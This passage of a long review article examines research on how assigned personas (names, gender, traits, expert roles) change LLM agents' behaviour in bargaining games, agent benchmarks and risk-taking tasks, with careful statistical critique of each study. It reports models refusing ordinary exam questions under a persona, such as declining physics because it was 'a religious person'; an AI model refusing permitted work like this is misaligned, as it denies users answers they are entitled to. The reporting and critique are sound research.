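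Agreeable personas have the most predictable effect. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* cites work by Sakai and colleagues (2026), who gave personality traits to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that agreeableness promoted cooperation in all three. Hostile personas are less reliable. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports that in 2,700 ultimatum games with six models, agents stopped following their personas when these called for extreme, uncooperative behavior. The paper suggests that this happens because of developers' later training of the models. If so, telling an agent to bargain ruthlessly may have less effect than telling it to be kind.

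The effect of a persona also depends on the rest of the setup. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), a study of cooperative and selfish agents, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B became more cooperative as the rounds went on. Mistral Large did so only when the penalties were mild.

### Haggling over a price

Negotiation resembles the purchasing agent's work more than either game does, but few experiments give the negotiators a gender or an ethnicity. Khaki and Choi, in the journal *Mathematics*, had GPT-4 Turbo play buyers and sellers, with male and female agents from four groups (White, Black, Asian and Latino). Players who knew the other side's gender and race made more profit than players in negotiations where this information was hidden. Giving buyers an additional persona meant to improve their bargaining reduced the biases.

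The finding about profit concerns the effect of knowing the counterpart's identity, not the effect of the agent's own. It also may not reflect stereotyping. A prompt that reveals the counterpart's gender and race is longer and describes the counterpart more vividly, and either difference could change how hard the agent bargains. The profits would show that the agents exploited a stereotype only if they depended on the counterpart's group, in the same direction across repeated runs and several descriptions of each group.

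Most studies of pay examine the advice that models give to a named user. Born and colleagues found that models recommended higher salaries to men and suggested negotiating ranges to them that were wider by an average of $2,961. A search found no study that had agents negotiate a salary for their own named character and also used several names per group and repeated runs of each prompt.

Trait personas, by contrast, strongly affect haggling. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, sellers with an altruistic persona won only 38 of 250 games. Competitive and cunning sellers won most often, and at the highest prices, against altruistic or cooperative buyers.

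Even so, a trait persona does not always change the outcome in the expected direction. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash negotiate over second-hand goods in English and in Korean. The cooperative buyer was told to concede readily, the headstrong buyer was told to start from its target price and concede slowly, and the neutral buyer was given no such instructions. The table shows how often the two sides reached a deal.

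| Buyer's persona | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

Compared with the neutral persona, the headstrong persona lowered the rate of deals by 13.9 percentage points in Korean but raised it by 9 points in English. The difference between these effects was statistically significant in a comparison Eom and Khandwekar had planned in advance (adjusted p = 0.039), although the experiment covered only 12 items for sale.

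The neutral buyer's behavior explains much of this difference. In English, when the seller was in no hurry, neutral buyers usually treated their private target price as a hard limit and walked away. The "headstrong" persona told the buyer to concede slowly, which implies that it may concede, so the persona may have made the English buyer more flexible than having no persona at all. The effect of a persona therefore depends on what the agent would have done without it. Eom and Khandwekar also translated the persona into Korean, so part of the difference could come from stronger or weaker wording in the translation.

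Buyers can close many deals and still get poor prices. In English negotiations where the seller had no urgent need for cash, cooperative buyers closed every deal but paid almost the seller's target price. Their average price was 0.94 on a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the seller's.

### Whether any demographic persona has the same effect across models

No study has yet shown that assigning an agent a particular gender or ethnicity shifts its strategy in the same direction across models. The responder's title made a large difference in text-davinci-002, but using the name Joseph or Kelly made almost no difference in Gemma-7B, and the slight effect was in the opposite direction. Because these two experiments used different prompts and names, they are a poor test of whether models agree. Testing many models with the same personas and games would be better.

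In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had 22 models play 13 games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and repeated the games with demographic labels in the prompt. The effects differed by model. GPT-4o reasoned more deeply about strategy with female traits than with male ones, and Gemma 2 27B reasoned more deeply with heterosexual identities than with other sexual orientations.

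"Deeper reasoning" has a technical meaning here. The researchers assumed that players reason at different levels. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and each higher level responds to the levels below it. A player at level $k$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P_k(a)=\frac{e^{\gamma k U_k(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\gamma k U_k(b)}}$$

where $U_k(a)$ is the payoff that the player expects from the action, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly payoffs influence choices in that game. The researchers then estimated the average level that best fits how often a model chose each action.

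In the prisoner's dilemma, this measure confounds reasoning with selfishness. With the Split or Steal payoffs, a level-0 player steals half the time. A level-1 player expects 3 points from stealing and 1.5 from splitting against that partner, so with $\gamma = 1$ it steals in 82% of games. Because stealing always earns more points, players at every level steal at least half the time. An agent that usually splits therefore gets the lowest possible score, even if it understands the game perfectly and prefers to cooperate. If a female label raised GPT-4o's score in this game, it would have made the agent less cooperative but not necessarily better at reasoning.

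The effects may change when a model is trained further. Jia and colleagues found biases in a version of Llama that had been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, but none in the original Llama. With 22 models and several attributes tested, some differences would also appear by chance. A company that tests its purchasing agent under the names Emily and Greg would therefore have to repeat the test when it switches to a new model.

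## Task performance under an assigned persona

A persona that makes an agent worse at its job can look like one that changes the agent's preferences. Suppose the purchasing agent needs delivery within 21 days but picks a supplier that quotes 25. The agent may be willing to risk a late delivery, or it may have misread the deadline.

An experimenter can tell whether a persona causes errors or changes preferences by testing several offers. Suppose a persona makes the agent choose at random in a share $e$ of runs. If the agent would otherwise accept an offer with probability $q$, it now accepts with probability $(1-e)q + e/2$. When $e$ is 20%, the agent accepts a good offer 82% of the time instead of 90%, and a bad offer 18% of the time instead of 10%. An agent that had become more willing to buy would accept both more often. An experimenter who tested only the good offer would wrongly conclude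 that the persona made the agent harder to please.

Tasks with a right answer reduce this ambiguity, so research on personas and skill relies on exam questions and tasks that software can check.

### Exam questions and refusals

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), an early large test, assigned 19 personas, such as "a religious person" and "a lifelong Republican", to a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Under each persona, the model answered 24 sets of questions on mathematics, law, medicine, programming and other subjects. The researchers averaged nine runs for each persona and question set, three with each of three wordings of the persona instruction.

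The model's accuracy was on average 33% lower with the persona "a physically-disabled person" than with "an able-bodied person". This is a relative drop, so a fall from 60% correct to 40% would count as 33%. The religious persona scored more than 35% below a neutral persona, "a human", and 69% below it in college chemistry. The personas for a man, a woman and a Caucasian person had no significant overall drop. The neutral persona did about as well as no persona, so assigning a persona did not by itself lower the scores.

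Refusals caused much of the drop in scores. The model sometimes declined to answer a physics question, saying that as a religious person it lacked the expertise. Refusals made up 58% of the errors for the disabled persona and 49% for the religious one, but less than 11% for personas defined by race, gender or politics. When the researchers compared only questions that the model answered under both personas, large gaps remained on some subjects, so a lower score can also reflect poorer reasoning.

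The instructions may have enlarged the effect. One of them required the model's responses to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". That encourages the model to answer according to how much chemistry it expects a religious person to know, although the assumption that such a person knows little comes from the model. The size of the effect also varied with the wording. The average drop for the disabled persona was 53% under one of the three instructions, compared with 40% across all three.

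The effect also varied between models. With a single instruction and a single run, a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 performed significantly worse under all 12 personas tested than under the neutral persona. GPT-4-Turbo, from the same month, differed significantly under only five of the 12, and the differences were much smaller. These results are a good reason to test for such effects, but they don't reliably indicate how large the effects would be in a current model.

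### Five tasks for agents

Cao and colleagues tested personas on agent tasks rather than exams. They assigned 23 personas to GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, and had each model play a card game, do simulated household chores, run operating-system commands, query databases and shop online.

The largest changes came in the card game, which *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. The agent plays against a simple program. Each side has four fish with different skills, and the agent chooses which of its fish attacks and which opposing fish to target. The table shows the change in score, in points, under personas based on race or origin.

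| Model | Score with no persona | Black | White | Asian | from Africa | from Europe | from America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | −7.3 | −11.5 | −11.2 | −7.6 | −8.1 | −19.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | −5.6 | +5.8 | −23.4 | −26.2 | −12.5 | −11.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.7 | −15.9 | −23.8 | −3.8 | −16.2 | −9.7 | −12.1 |

Scores on other tasks changed much less under the same personas, by at most 2.7 points for database tasks, 3.0 for shopping tasks, and 6.3 for operating-system tasks. Cao and colleagues conclude that personas mainly disrupt strategic reasoning and planning, and that some of the changes mirror human stereotypes.

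The results do not fit a simple stereotype shared by all three models, because the same persona could raise one model's score and lower another's. In the card game, the "White" persona produced Qwen3's largest drop but DeepSeek's only gain. The "Asian" persona lowered DeepSeek's score by 23.4 points and Qwen3's by only 3.8. A Christian persona lowered DeepSeek's score from 71.2 to 48.5 but slightly improved GPT-4o-mini's. In the household tasks, Qwen3 did best as a student and worse as a developer.

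### Fifty chores and twenty card games

The number of tasks helps explain the disagreement. Cao and colleagues do not state how many tasks they used, but their scores match the sizes of AgentBench's standard test sets, which contain 50 household tasks, 144 operating-system tasks and 300 database tasks. Every household score in the race and origin results is a multiple of two percentage points, as it would be with 50 tasks. GPT-4o-mini's operating-system score of 34.0% corresponds to 49 out of 144, and its database score of 50.7% to 152 out of 300.

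With 50 tasks and a success rate of 52%, the standard error of a household score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

or about 7 percentage points. Because every persona faced the same tasks, a comparison between two personas can be more precise than this, but small differences still mean little. GPT-4o-mini completed about 23 household tasks as a man, 26 with no persona and 28 as a woman. Cao and colleagues link the man's lower score to stereotypes about domestic skill. Yet the gap from the baseline is three tasks, and even if the persona changed only those three results, all three would go the same way by chance one time in four.

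The card game has the fewest trials, with only 20 games in the standard test set. That number can't be checked from the scores, which combine the win rate (70% of the score) with the damage inflicted (30%). The game also involves luck, since some fish have a 30% chance of avoiding any attack. With 20 games, chance alone would give each score a standard error of about 8 points. The standard deviation of the six persona scores is 4.5 points for GPT-4o-mini, 6.8 for Qwen3 and 11.7 for DeepSeek. Most of the differences between identities could therefore be luck.

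Seventeen of the 18 scores in the table are below their model's baseline, which would be unlikely if the added text had no effect. In that case, the baseline would be equally likely to take any rank among a model's seven scores, and the chance of at least 17 scores falling below their baselines would be 4 in 343, or about 1%. The average drop is also similar across the models, at 10.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 12.3 for DeepSeek and 13.6 for Qwen3.

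This similarity may come from the scripted exchange that assigns each role, which the baseline lacked. If adding that exchange lowered the score whatever the role, only about 14 of the 26.2 points that DeepSeek lost as "from Africa" would be specific to that persona. Those 14 points are less than two standard errors, and they come from the persona with the largest shortfall of the model's six.

DeepSeek scored above its baseline with the religious personas "Jewish" and "Chinese Traditional", which complicates this explanation. A direct test would keep the exchange but assign a neutral role, as Gupta and colleagues did with "a human". Without that control, the experiment offers some evidence that the added text made agents play worse, but very little evidence that race or origin did.

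### A board game with personas as settings

In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) had 50 personas compete at PERIL, a world-conquest game similar to Risk. Each tournament had 1,225 two-player games, and this large number makes differences between personas easier to detect.

Before the game, the language model set weights for rules such as "attack if you have at least twice as many units". A program then chose each move by scoring every legal move with those weights and drawing one at random, favoring moves with higher scores.

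The researchers tried two ways of turning a persona into weights. In the first, the model set the weights directly. In the second, it responded in character to questionnaire statements such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions", and a fixed formula converted its responses into weights. The personas were short descriptions, chosen from 175,000 candidates to differ as much as possible in traits such as strategic thinking and appetite for risk.

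The table lists some of the best and worst personas in the first tournament that used GPT-4o's questionnaire answers. The rating estimates skill from wins and losses.

| Persona | Rating |
|---|---|
| Geopolitical strategist who appears on television networks | 28.08 |
| Government agency that plans land use | 27.89 |
| Competitive college football player | 27.81 |
| Retired CIA intelligence officer | 27.35 |
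| Healthcare blogger who spreads vaccine misinformation | 21.83 |
| Struggling high school student | 21.70 |
| Young child laughing at a street performer | 18.64 |

Before the games, another model rated each persona's strategic thinking. With the questionnaire, these ratings correlated with success at 0.49 in one tournament and 0.40 in the other. When GPT-4o set the weights directly, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.05. So a model may recognize that a strategist should play differently from a child but not apply this to its decisions. Licato and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire helps by applying a trait more evenly across the rules.

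Any single persona's rank is uncertain because the rankings in the two questionnaire tournaments correlated at only 0.278. A third tournament could easily produce a different top five. The link with strategic thinking is better supported because it appeared in both tournaments. But "geopolitical strategist" describes someone who should be good at this game, so the result is little evidence of how a name or gender affects play. The personas also played only against each other, so it is unknown whether any of them would beat an agent without a persona.

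### Expert titles and bare names

Developers often write "you are an expert" in the hope of better answers. *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, from the Wharton School, tested this on six models with hundreds of graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

Expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy, though Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception. Expert personas from the wrong field sometimes did worse, partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash refused some questions outside its assigned specialty. Telling a model that it was a toddler consistently lowered accuracy, while the effect of "layperson" varied between models. Personas therefore seem to suppress a model's knowledge more readily than they add to it.

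An expert persona can lower accuracy even when it matches the subject. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested six models with downloadable weights. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a brief expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. Expert personas improved answers to some open-ended requests, such as extracting information from a text, where format and tone affect the grade.

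The choice of persona sometimes made little difference. In two models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, every persona improved performance in reasoning, coding and science, and an expert persona in the relevant subject helped little more than a random one. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the extra text, which may prompt these models to reason at greater length.

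*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of a name alone. It tested nine models with prompts such as "Your name is Gustavo" and "Your name is Fatima", using twelve names, and measured accuracy on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions. Other prompts stated a favorite color, which works much like a filler control. In the worst case, such irrelevant details lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points.

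That figure reflects the worst prompt, not the typical effect of a name, because the researchers compared each task's baseline with the lowest score among the irrelevant personas. If names have no effect and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest of twelve scores will on average fall 3.3 points below their mean. A 30-point drop is far too large to be chance, since even the smallest task had 200 questions. But the measure does not show whether women's names or names from a particular culture lower scores more. Giving the model a favorite color also lowered scores, which suggests sensitivity to wording rather than bias about who is good at algebra.

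### Tests on newer models

In experiments on more recent models, personas had small effects on accuracy in some tasks and large effects on whether models followed instructions. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) assigned models personas that combined a race, a gender and an age. On a labeling task, accuracy with the best-scoring personas differed from accuracy with no persona by only around one percentage point.

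In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They collected real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, such as data scientist, and wrote a second version of each request without the role. Both versions had the same format requirements, such as answering in exactly eight sentences or ending with a set phrase. Software checked whether each answer met these requirements, and another language model graded its content. The table shows the results for five of the models.

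| Model | Requirements met, no persona | Requirements met, with persona | Change in expert depth (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | +0.96 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | +0.99 |

The persona reduced compliance in all eight models, by 17 to 30 percentage points, and longer answers do not explain the drop. But most models also included more expert detail in their answers. A purchasing agent told to act as a procurement manager might therefore analyze the offers more thoroughly but return the order in a format the company's software cannot read.

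The persona may not account for the full size of the drop. With a persona, all eight models met the requirements between 52% and 60% of the time, a narrow range for models of such different ability. Some requirements may have conflicted with the assigned role, or the rewriting may have introduced other differences between the two versions. The personas were mostly jobs or areas of expertise, so the result may not apply to names.

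Even so, a drop in compliance could help explain the card-game scores. In AgentBench, an agent that fails five times to return a legal move in the required format loses the game immediately. If the added exchange made the models worse at following the format, they would lose more games even if their strategy were no worse. Cao and colleagues do not report how many games ended this way. A count of illegal moves under each persona would help show whether the agents reasoned badly or only answered in the wrong format.

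## Risk-taking

Suppose someone can have either $8 for certain or a ticket with a 50% chance of $20 and a 50% chance of nothing. The ticket pays $10 on average, so a person who takes the $8 gives up $2 of average winnings to avoid the uncertainty. Economists call that person risk-averse. A risk-neutral person values the ticket at exactly $10. A risk-seeking person values it at more than $10, and so might turn down a sure $10.50 to keep it. A person's certainty equivalent for the ticket is the sure amount they consider just as good as the ticket.

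Researchers often summarize such choices in one number, $\alpha$, by assuming that a gain of $x$ dollars has a value of $x^\alpha$. If the person takes the odds at face value, the ticket's certainty equivalent is

$$20 \times 0.5^{1/\alpha}$$

An $\alpha$ below 1 means risk aversion. The usual benchmark for people, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper, is 0.88, which makes the ticket worth $9.10. The parameter $\lambda$ measures loss aversion. Their benchmark of 2.25 means that losing $10 weighs a little more than twice as much as winning $10.

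Experiments on personas and risk use three kinds of test that are easy to confuse. In a prediction test, the model reads about a person, say Emily, and predicts how she feels about risk. In a role-play test, the prompt tells the model to be Emily, and the model makes the choice itself. In a stated-attitude test, the prompt includes the attitude, as in "you are risk-tolerant", and the model then chooses. A model could predict that Emily is cautious and still take the same risks when playing her as when playing Greg.

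### From predicting a choice to making it

*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with 400 short biographies written by a Qwen model, half of them of men and half of women. The models first classified each person as a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investor. They then played each person and divided $10 between a stock fund and US Treasury notes, given the past returns of both. Finally, they played each person in a series of choices between lotteries and sure amounts.

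| Measure | Llama, men | Llama, women | OLMo, men | OLMo, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16.0% | 90.0% |
| Classified as risk-loving | 44.0% | 4.0% | 66.0% | 4.5% |
| Invested in stocks, out of $10 | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| $\alpha$ from lottery choices | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |

The gap between men and women is smaller when a model chooses as a person than when it describes that person. Llama classified nearly all the women as risk-averse, yet when it played them, it put more than half of their money in stocks. In the lotteries, the gap nearly disappears. With Llama's values of $\alpha$, the $20 ticket is worth about $11.32 to the men and $11.33 to the women.

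Liu and colleagues regard the lottery result as a failure, because they expected the models to reproduce a difference they consider well established in people. They suggest that the models cannot yet apply a persona to a complicated decision. A simpler explanation is that the prompt listed the average payoff of each lottery next to a list of sure amounts, so a model could ignore the biography and answer by comparing numbers.

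None of the three tests isolates gender, because the biographies differ in many other ways. One biography describes Hassan, a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who is interested in day trading. If the Qwen model gave such hobbies mainly to men, Llama and OLMo may have responded to the day trading rather than to gender.

Liu and colleagues also trained models to match their personas' risk attitudes more closely, using target attitudes from the classification test. This training would probably teach a model to reproduce the large gender gap from its predictions in its choices.

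### Playing real respondents and imaginary gamblers

A role-play test is more informative when the people the model portrays have answered the same questions. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used answers to lottery questions from 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. GPT-4o and o1-mini were given each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and had to choose as that person.

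GPT-4o was more risk-averse than the real respondents in all four cities, and o1-mini was in three. In Nanjing, the average estimates correspond to an $\alpha$ of 0.87 for the respondents and 0.64 for GPT-4o. At those values, the $20 ticket would be worth $9.02 to the respondents and $6.81 to the model playing them. The instructions may have contributed to this caution because they told the model to weigh expected income against "the potential risks".

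Song and colleagues do not report separate results for simulated men and women. But the respondents in Dhaka were all male taxi drivers, and both models also simulated them as far too cautious, so a stereotype about women cannot explain the whole error. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese also lowered GPT-4o's $\alpha$ for the same Nanjing respondents from 0.64 to 0.05, which is close to refusing any risk.

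Some role-play experiments produce much larger differences. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), GPT-4.1 played a simulated slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person. It played up to 50 rounds, and in each round it chose whether to bet or stop and rated the risk from 0 to 100.

| Persona | Starting balance | Stated goal | Mean rounds played | Mean risk score (standard deviation) |
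|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 | 17.5 (14.5) |
| Middle-income | $500 | Achieve steady growth while managing risk | 7.8 | 40.2 (9.6) |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve finances | 37.4 | 63.4 (5.9) |

The risk scores of the rich and poor personas differ by more than four standard deviations:

$$d=\frac{63.36-17.53}{\sqrt{(14.45^2+5.94^2)/2}}\approx 4.15$$

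Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.8 large. The effect here is 4.15, partly because GPT-4.1 portrays a poor gambler in almost the same way every time. The poor persona's scores hardly varied, and they were about the same in round 50 as in round 1, whatever the machine had paid out. Real poor people presumably differ much more in how they gamble. The effect size divides the 46-point gap between personas by how much the model's answers vary when it plays the same character repeatedly, not by how much people differ from each other. If the scores within each persona had a standard deviation of 25 points, the same gap would be an effect of 1.8.

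The experiment also cannot show that wealth caused the gap, because each persona had its own goal. The rich persona was told to avoid unnecessary risk and usually stopped after one round. Dubedy correctly points out that the prompts did not specify how long to play or how to rate the risk, but they did indicate whether to be cautious. Giving all three personas the same goal would show how much of the gap remains.

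### When only the name or gender changes

The cleanest test of a name so far is the gambling experiment by Corazzini and colleagues, who also ran the ultimatum game with Joseph and Kelly. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters chose between gambles and sure amounts in 56 situations, 100 times each, without a persona, as Joseph and as Kelly. The personas had no biography, occupation or goal that could explain a difference.

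| Estimate | No persona | Joseph | Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ (gains) | 1.062 | 1.091 | 1.091 |
| Weighting of probabilities (gains) | 1.001 | 0.969 | 0.970 |
| $\lambda$ (loss aversion) | 1.542 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Curvature for losses | 0.932 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Weighting of probabilities (losses) | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

For gains, the name makes almost no difference. The $20 ticket is worth about $10.59 to both Joseph and Kelly, and the values differ by less than a tenth of a cent, even including the slight difference in how the model weighted probabilities.

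The loss estimates are weak evidence both that having a name matters and that its gender does not. Without a persona, the model weighed losses more heavily than gains, and with either name it weighed them less heavily. But the estimates for the two names are round numbers and identical to three decimals, which can happen when a fitting procedure stops at a preset limit. The model of choice also fits the losses considerably worse than the gains.

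The experiment also used only one name for each gender, so its result may not apply to other names. Still, it is the only experiment discussed here that varied just the name and its pronouns, and it found no difference in risk-taking.

An older experiment used explicit labels and found a small effect in an unexpected direction. In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro choose between lotteries. They built personas by randomly combining sex, age, education level, marital status and a rural or urban home. This is an advantage over ready-made biographies, because sex is associated with traits such as age or occupation only by chance.

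ChatGPT was significantly less risk-averse with the female label than with the male one. The label did not significantly change risk aversion in the other two models, although it changed how Claude weighted probabilities. Jia and colleagues estimated three measures for each of three models, which gave them nine chances to find an effect of sex. If the label had no effect and the tests were independent, two or more of the nine would still be significant at the 5% level about 7% of the time. The ChatGPT result is a reason to repeat the experiment on current models, but it isn't enough evidence to expect an agent with a woman's name to make riskier decisions.

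Claude also became more risk-averse when given the persona of a gay, bisexual, asexual or disabled person. Any demographic profile made ChatGPT much more willing to take risks and Gemini more cautious than they were without one, so a test of gender has to compare a female persona with a male one rather than with no persona.

All of these gender comparisons rely on lotteries, which may reveal little about other kinds of risky decisions. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 547 people and 54 models without assigned personas. It used lotteries, questionnaires about risk, and everyday dilemmas such as whether to pay to retrain for a new career. A model's questionnaire answers predicted how risky its advice on the dilemmas was, but its lottery choices did not. The same was true of people when they rated advice on their own dilemmas.

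The result from Fish and colleagues is about differences between models, and it might not hold for differences between names within one model. But it weakens any inference from how an agent values lotteries to how it makes decisions at work. A purchasing agent could value the $20 ticket the same whether it is named Emily or Greg, yet pick a cheap supplier with a record of late deliveries more often under one name than the other. To find out, a developer would have to test the choice of supplier itself, with many names.

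### Do models exaggerate the gender gap in people?

Comparing AI agents with people is difficult because studies of people disagree. Croson and Gneezy (2009) concluded in an influential review that women are generally more risk-averse than men. According to Liu and colleagues, the review's possible explanations include stronger emotional reactions to uncertainty and different perceptions of the odds.

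Individual studies of people disagree on whether gender affects risk-taking. Jia and colleagues list a Dutch study in which women were more averse to both risk and losses, and a German one in which gender affected willingness to take risks. They also list studies in India and Denmark that found no gender difference. *Price risk aversion vs payoff risk aversion* (2025), a laboratory study of gender, cites a 1999 experiment in which women's financial choices were not generally less risky than men's. Corazzini and colleagues contrast Croson and Gneezy with Bouchouicha and colleagues (2019), who found negligible gender effects. Differences in how researchers measure risk-taking may explain some of this disagreement, just as they affect the results for models.

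In the prediction test, the models almost certainly exaggerate the gap between women and men. Holt and Laury (2002) found that 66% of their American participants were risk-averse. If half of such a group were women and all of them were risk-averse, 32% of the men would be too. The gap would then be 68 percentage points, the largest possible. The gaps in Llama's and OLMo's classifications were 70 and 74 points. The comparison is rough because Holt and Laury inferred attitudes from lottery choices, while the models labeled investors. But a gap of this size would require nearly all women and few men to be risk-averse, and the studies of people report no such pattern.

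Part of the exaggeration may come from Liu and colleagues' decision to turn off random sampling. Like setting the temperature to zero, this can turn a slight difference in probability into opposite answers for women and men.

The role-play tests show no such exaggeration. When dividing the $10, Llama and OLMo invested less as women than as men, the direction Croson and Gneezy describe. The gap was 12% of the money for Llama and 6% for OLMo. Nobody gave the same task to people matching the biographies, so it is unknown whether the gap is larger than in people. In the lotteries, gender made no difference for Llama, OLMo or Qwen, and ChatGPT-4-Turbo reversed the usual human finding. If women are more risk-averse than men, these models understate the difference when they choose.

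All of these gender results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, most of them small, so current models may behave differently.

### Stating the attitude outright

Prompts that describe a disposition have much larger and more consistent effects than names do, although wording still matters. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports experiments that gave GPT-4o lists of adjectives for one personality trait at a time, at several levels of intensity. Without an assigned personality, the model was almost exactly risk-neutral. Openness to experience had the strongest effect, and its assigned level correlated at 0.63 with $\alpha$ for gains.

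That correlation means the assigned level accounts for about 40% of the variation in $\alpha$ (0.63² ≈ 0.40). In people, openness accounts for 22% of the variation in risk-taking, according to a meta-analysis the paper cites. The two figures are not directly comparable, because people are not assigned extreme personalities before a test. Greater openness made GPT-4o less cautious, but even the most open version never became risk-seeking for gains.

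By contrast, GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, took fewer risks overall when prompted to be more open. Its risk-taking mostly rose with openness within the low levels and within the high levels, as it does in people. But it dropped between the two ranges, where the prompt switched from adjectives such as "socially conservative" to their opposites. GPT-4-Turbo therefore seems to have responded more to the particular adjectives than to a single underlying trait.

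An explicit description of a risk attitude has a more direct effect. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play companies in a race to develop AI. Each round, a company chooses between "safe" development, which advances it 1 step, and "unsafe" development, which advances it 1.5 steps and earns more immediately. The company in front at the end wins 100 points, but it may then lose everything, and this risk rises with the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development.

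Each prompt described the company's executive as having one of six attitudes to risk. All seven models tested this way made unsafe choices more often when the executive had the boldest attitude than when the executive had the most cautious one.

| Model | Rise in unsafe choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 |
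| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.3 |

People's own attitudes to risk barely predicted how they played the same game. Before playing, 341 participants chose between gambles for real money, and these choices were almost uncorrelated with how often they later chose unsafe development (r = −0.015). The most and least risk-accepting groups differed by only about five percentage points in how often they chose it.

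These figures do not show that models have stronger risk preferences than people, because the researchers measured the participants' own attitudes once, before the race, but gave the models theirs as instructions in the prompt every round. A fairer comparison would give people a written instruction to act boldly, and many would probably follow it. Pham and colleagues therefore interpret the persona as a strong instruction about how to play, not as evidence of a stable preference.

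Such instructions do not always have the effect their wording suggests. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, agents built on Llama 3.3 70B searched for food at nine locations. Location 1 was worth 1 point and location 9 was worth 81, but a predator attacked more often at higher-numbered locations, and each attack cost 10 points. The agents had to learn the danger from experience.

| Persona or group | Mean location (standard deviation) | Mean points per round |
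|---|---|---|
| "Averse" | 3.11 (0.88) | 7.70 |
| "Neutral" | 4.45 (0.52) | 12.09 |
| "Risky" | 7.18 (0.60) | 14.68 |
| No persona | 4.26 (0.70) | 11.62 |
| People | 4.94 (1.36) | 11.40 |

Agents with the same persona vary clearly less than people do, as expected when many agents share a prompt. The averse and risky personas differ by about three times the standard deviation among people, so these two short descriptions separate the agents by far more than most people differ from each other.

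The averse persona instructed agents to weigh gains and losses evenly and described the best choice as having "the highest average payoff". Despite its label, it contained no instruction to be careful. An agent that followed it successfully would be risk-neutral, but these agents stayed near the safe end and earned the fewest points of the three personas. The researchers had chosen this persona because, in a trial of eight wordings, it made agents cautious but still responsive to the task.

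The two openly cautious wordings were unusable. One was an instruction to take the safe option whenever a choice involved risk, and the other was only to "lean toward the safer option". All 100 agents with these personas chose location 1 in every round, so they could never discover that moving forward a little would improve their results. A developer who adds a similar line to make a purchasing agent slightly more careful could end up with one that never tries a new supplier, however good the offer.

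## How a named agent treats others, and how others treat it

When an agent deals with someone else, its name can affect the outcome by changing how the agent behaves or how the other party responds. A supplier might quote Emily and Lakisha different prices, whereas a lottery's payout doesn't depend on the gambler's name. A final price, win rate or payment usually reflects both the agent's behavior and the other party's response.

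### Hiding the name from the other party

An experimenter can separate the two effects by independently choosing the name in the agent's prompt and the name the supplier sees. Software that passes messages between the agent and the supplier can replace the name before the supplier reads it. Suppose many runs of the chair purchase produce these average prices per chair.

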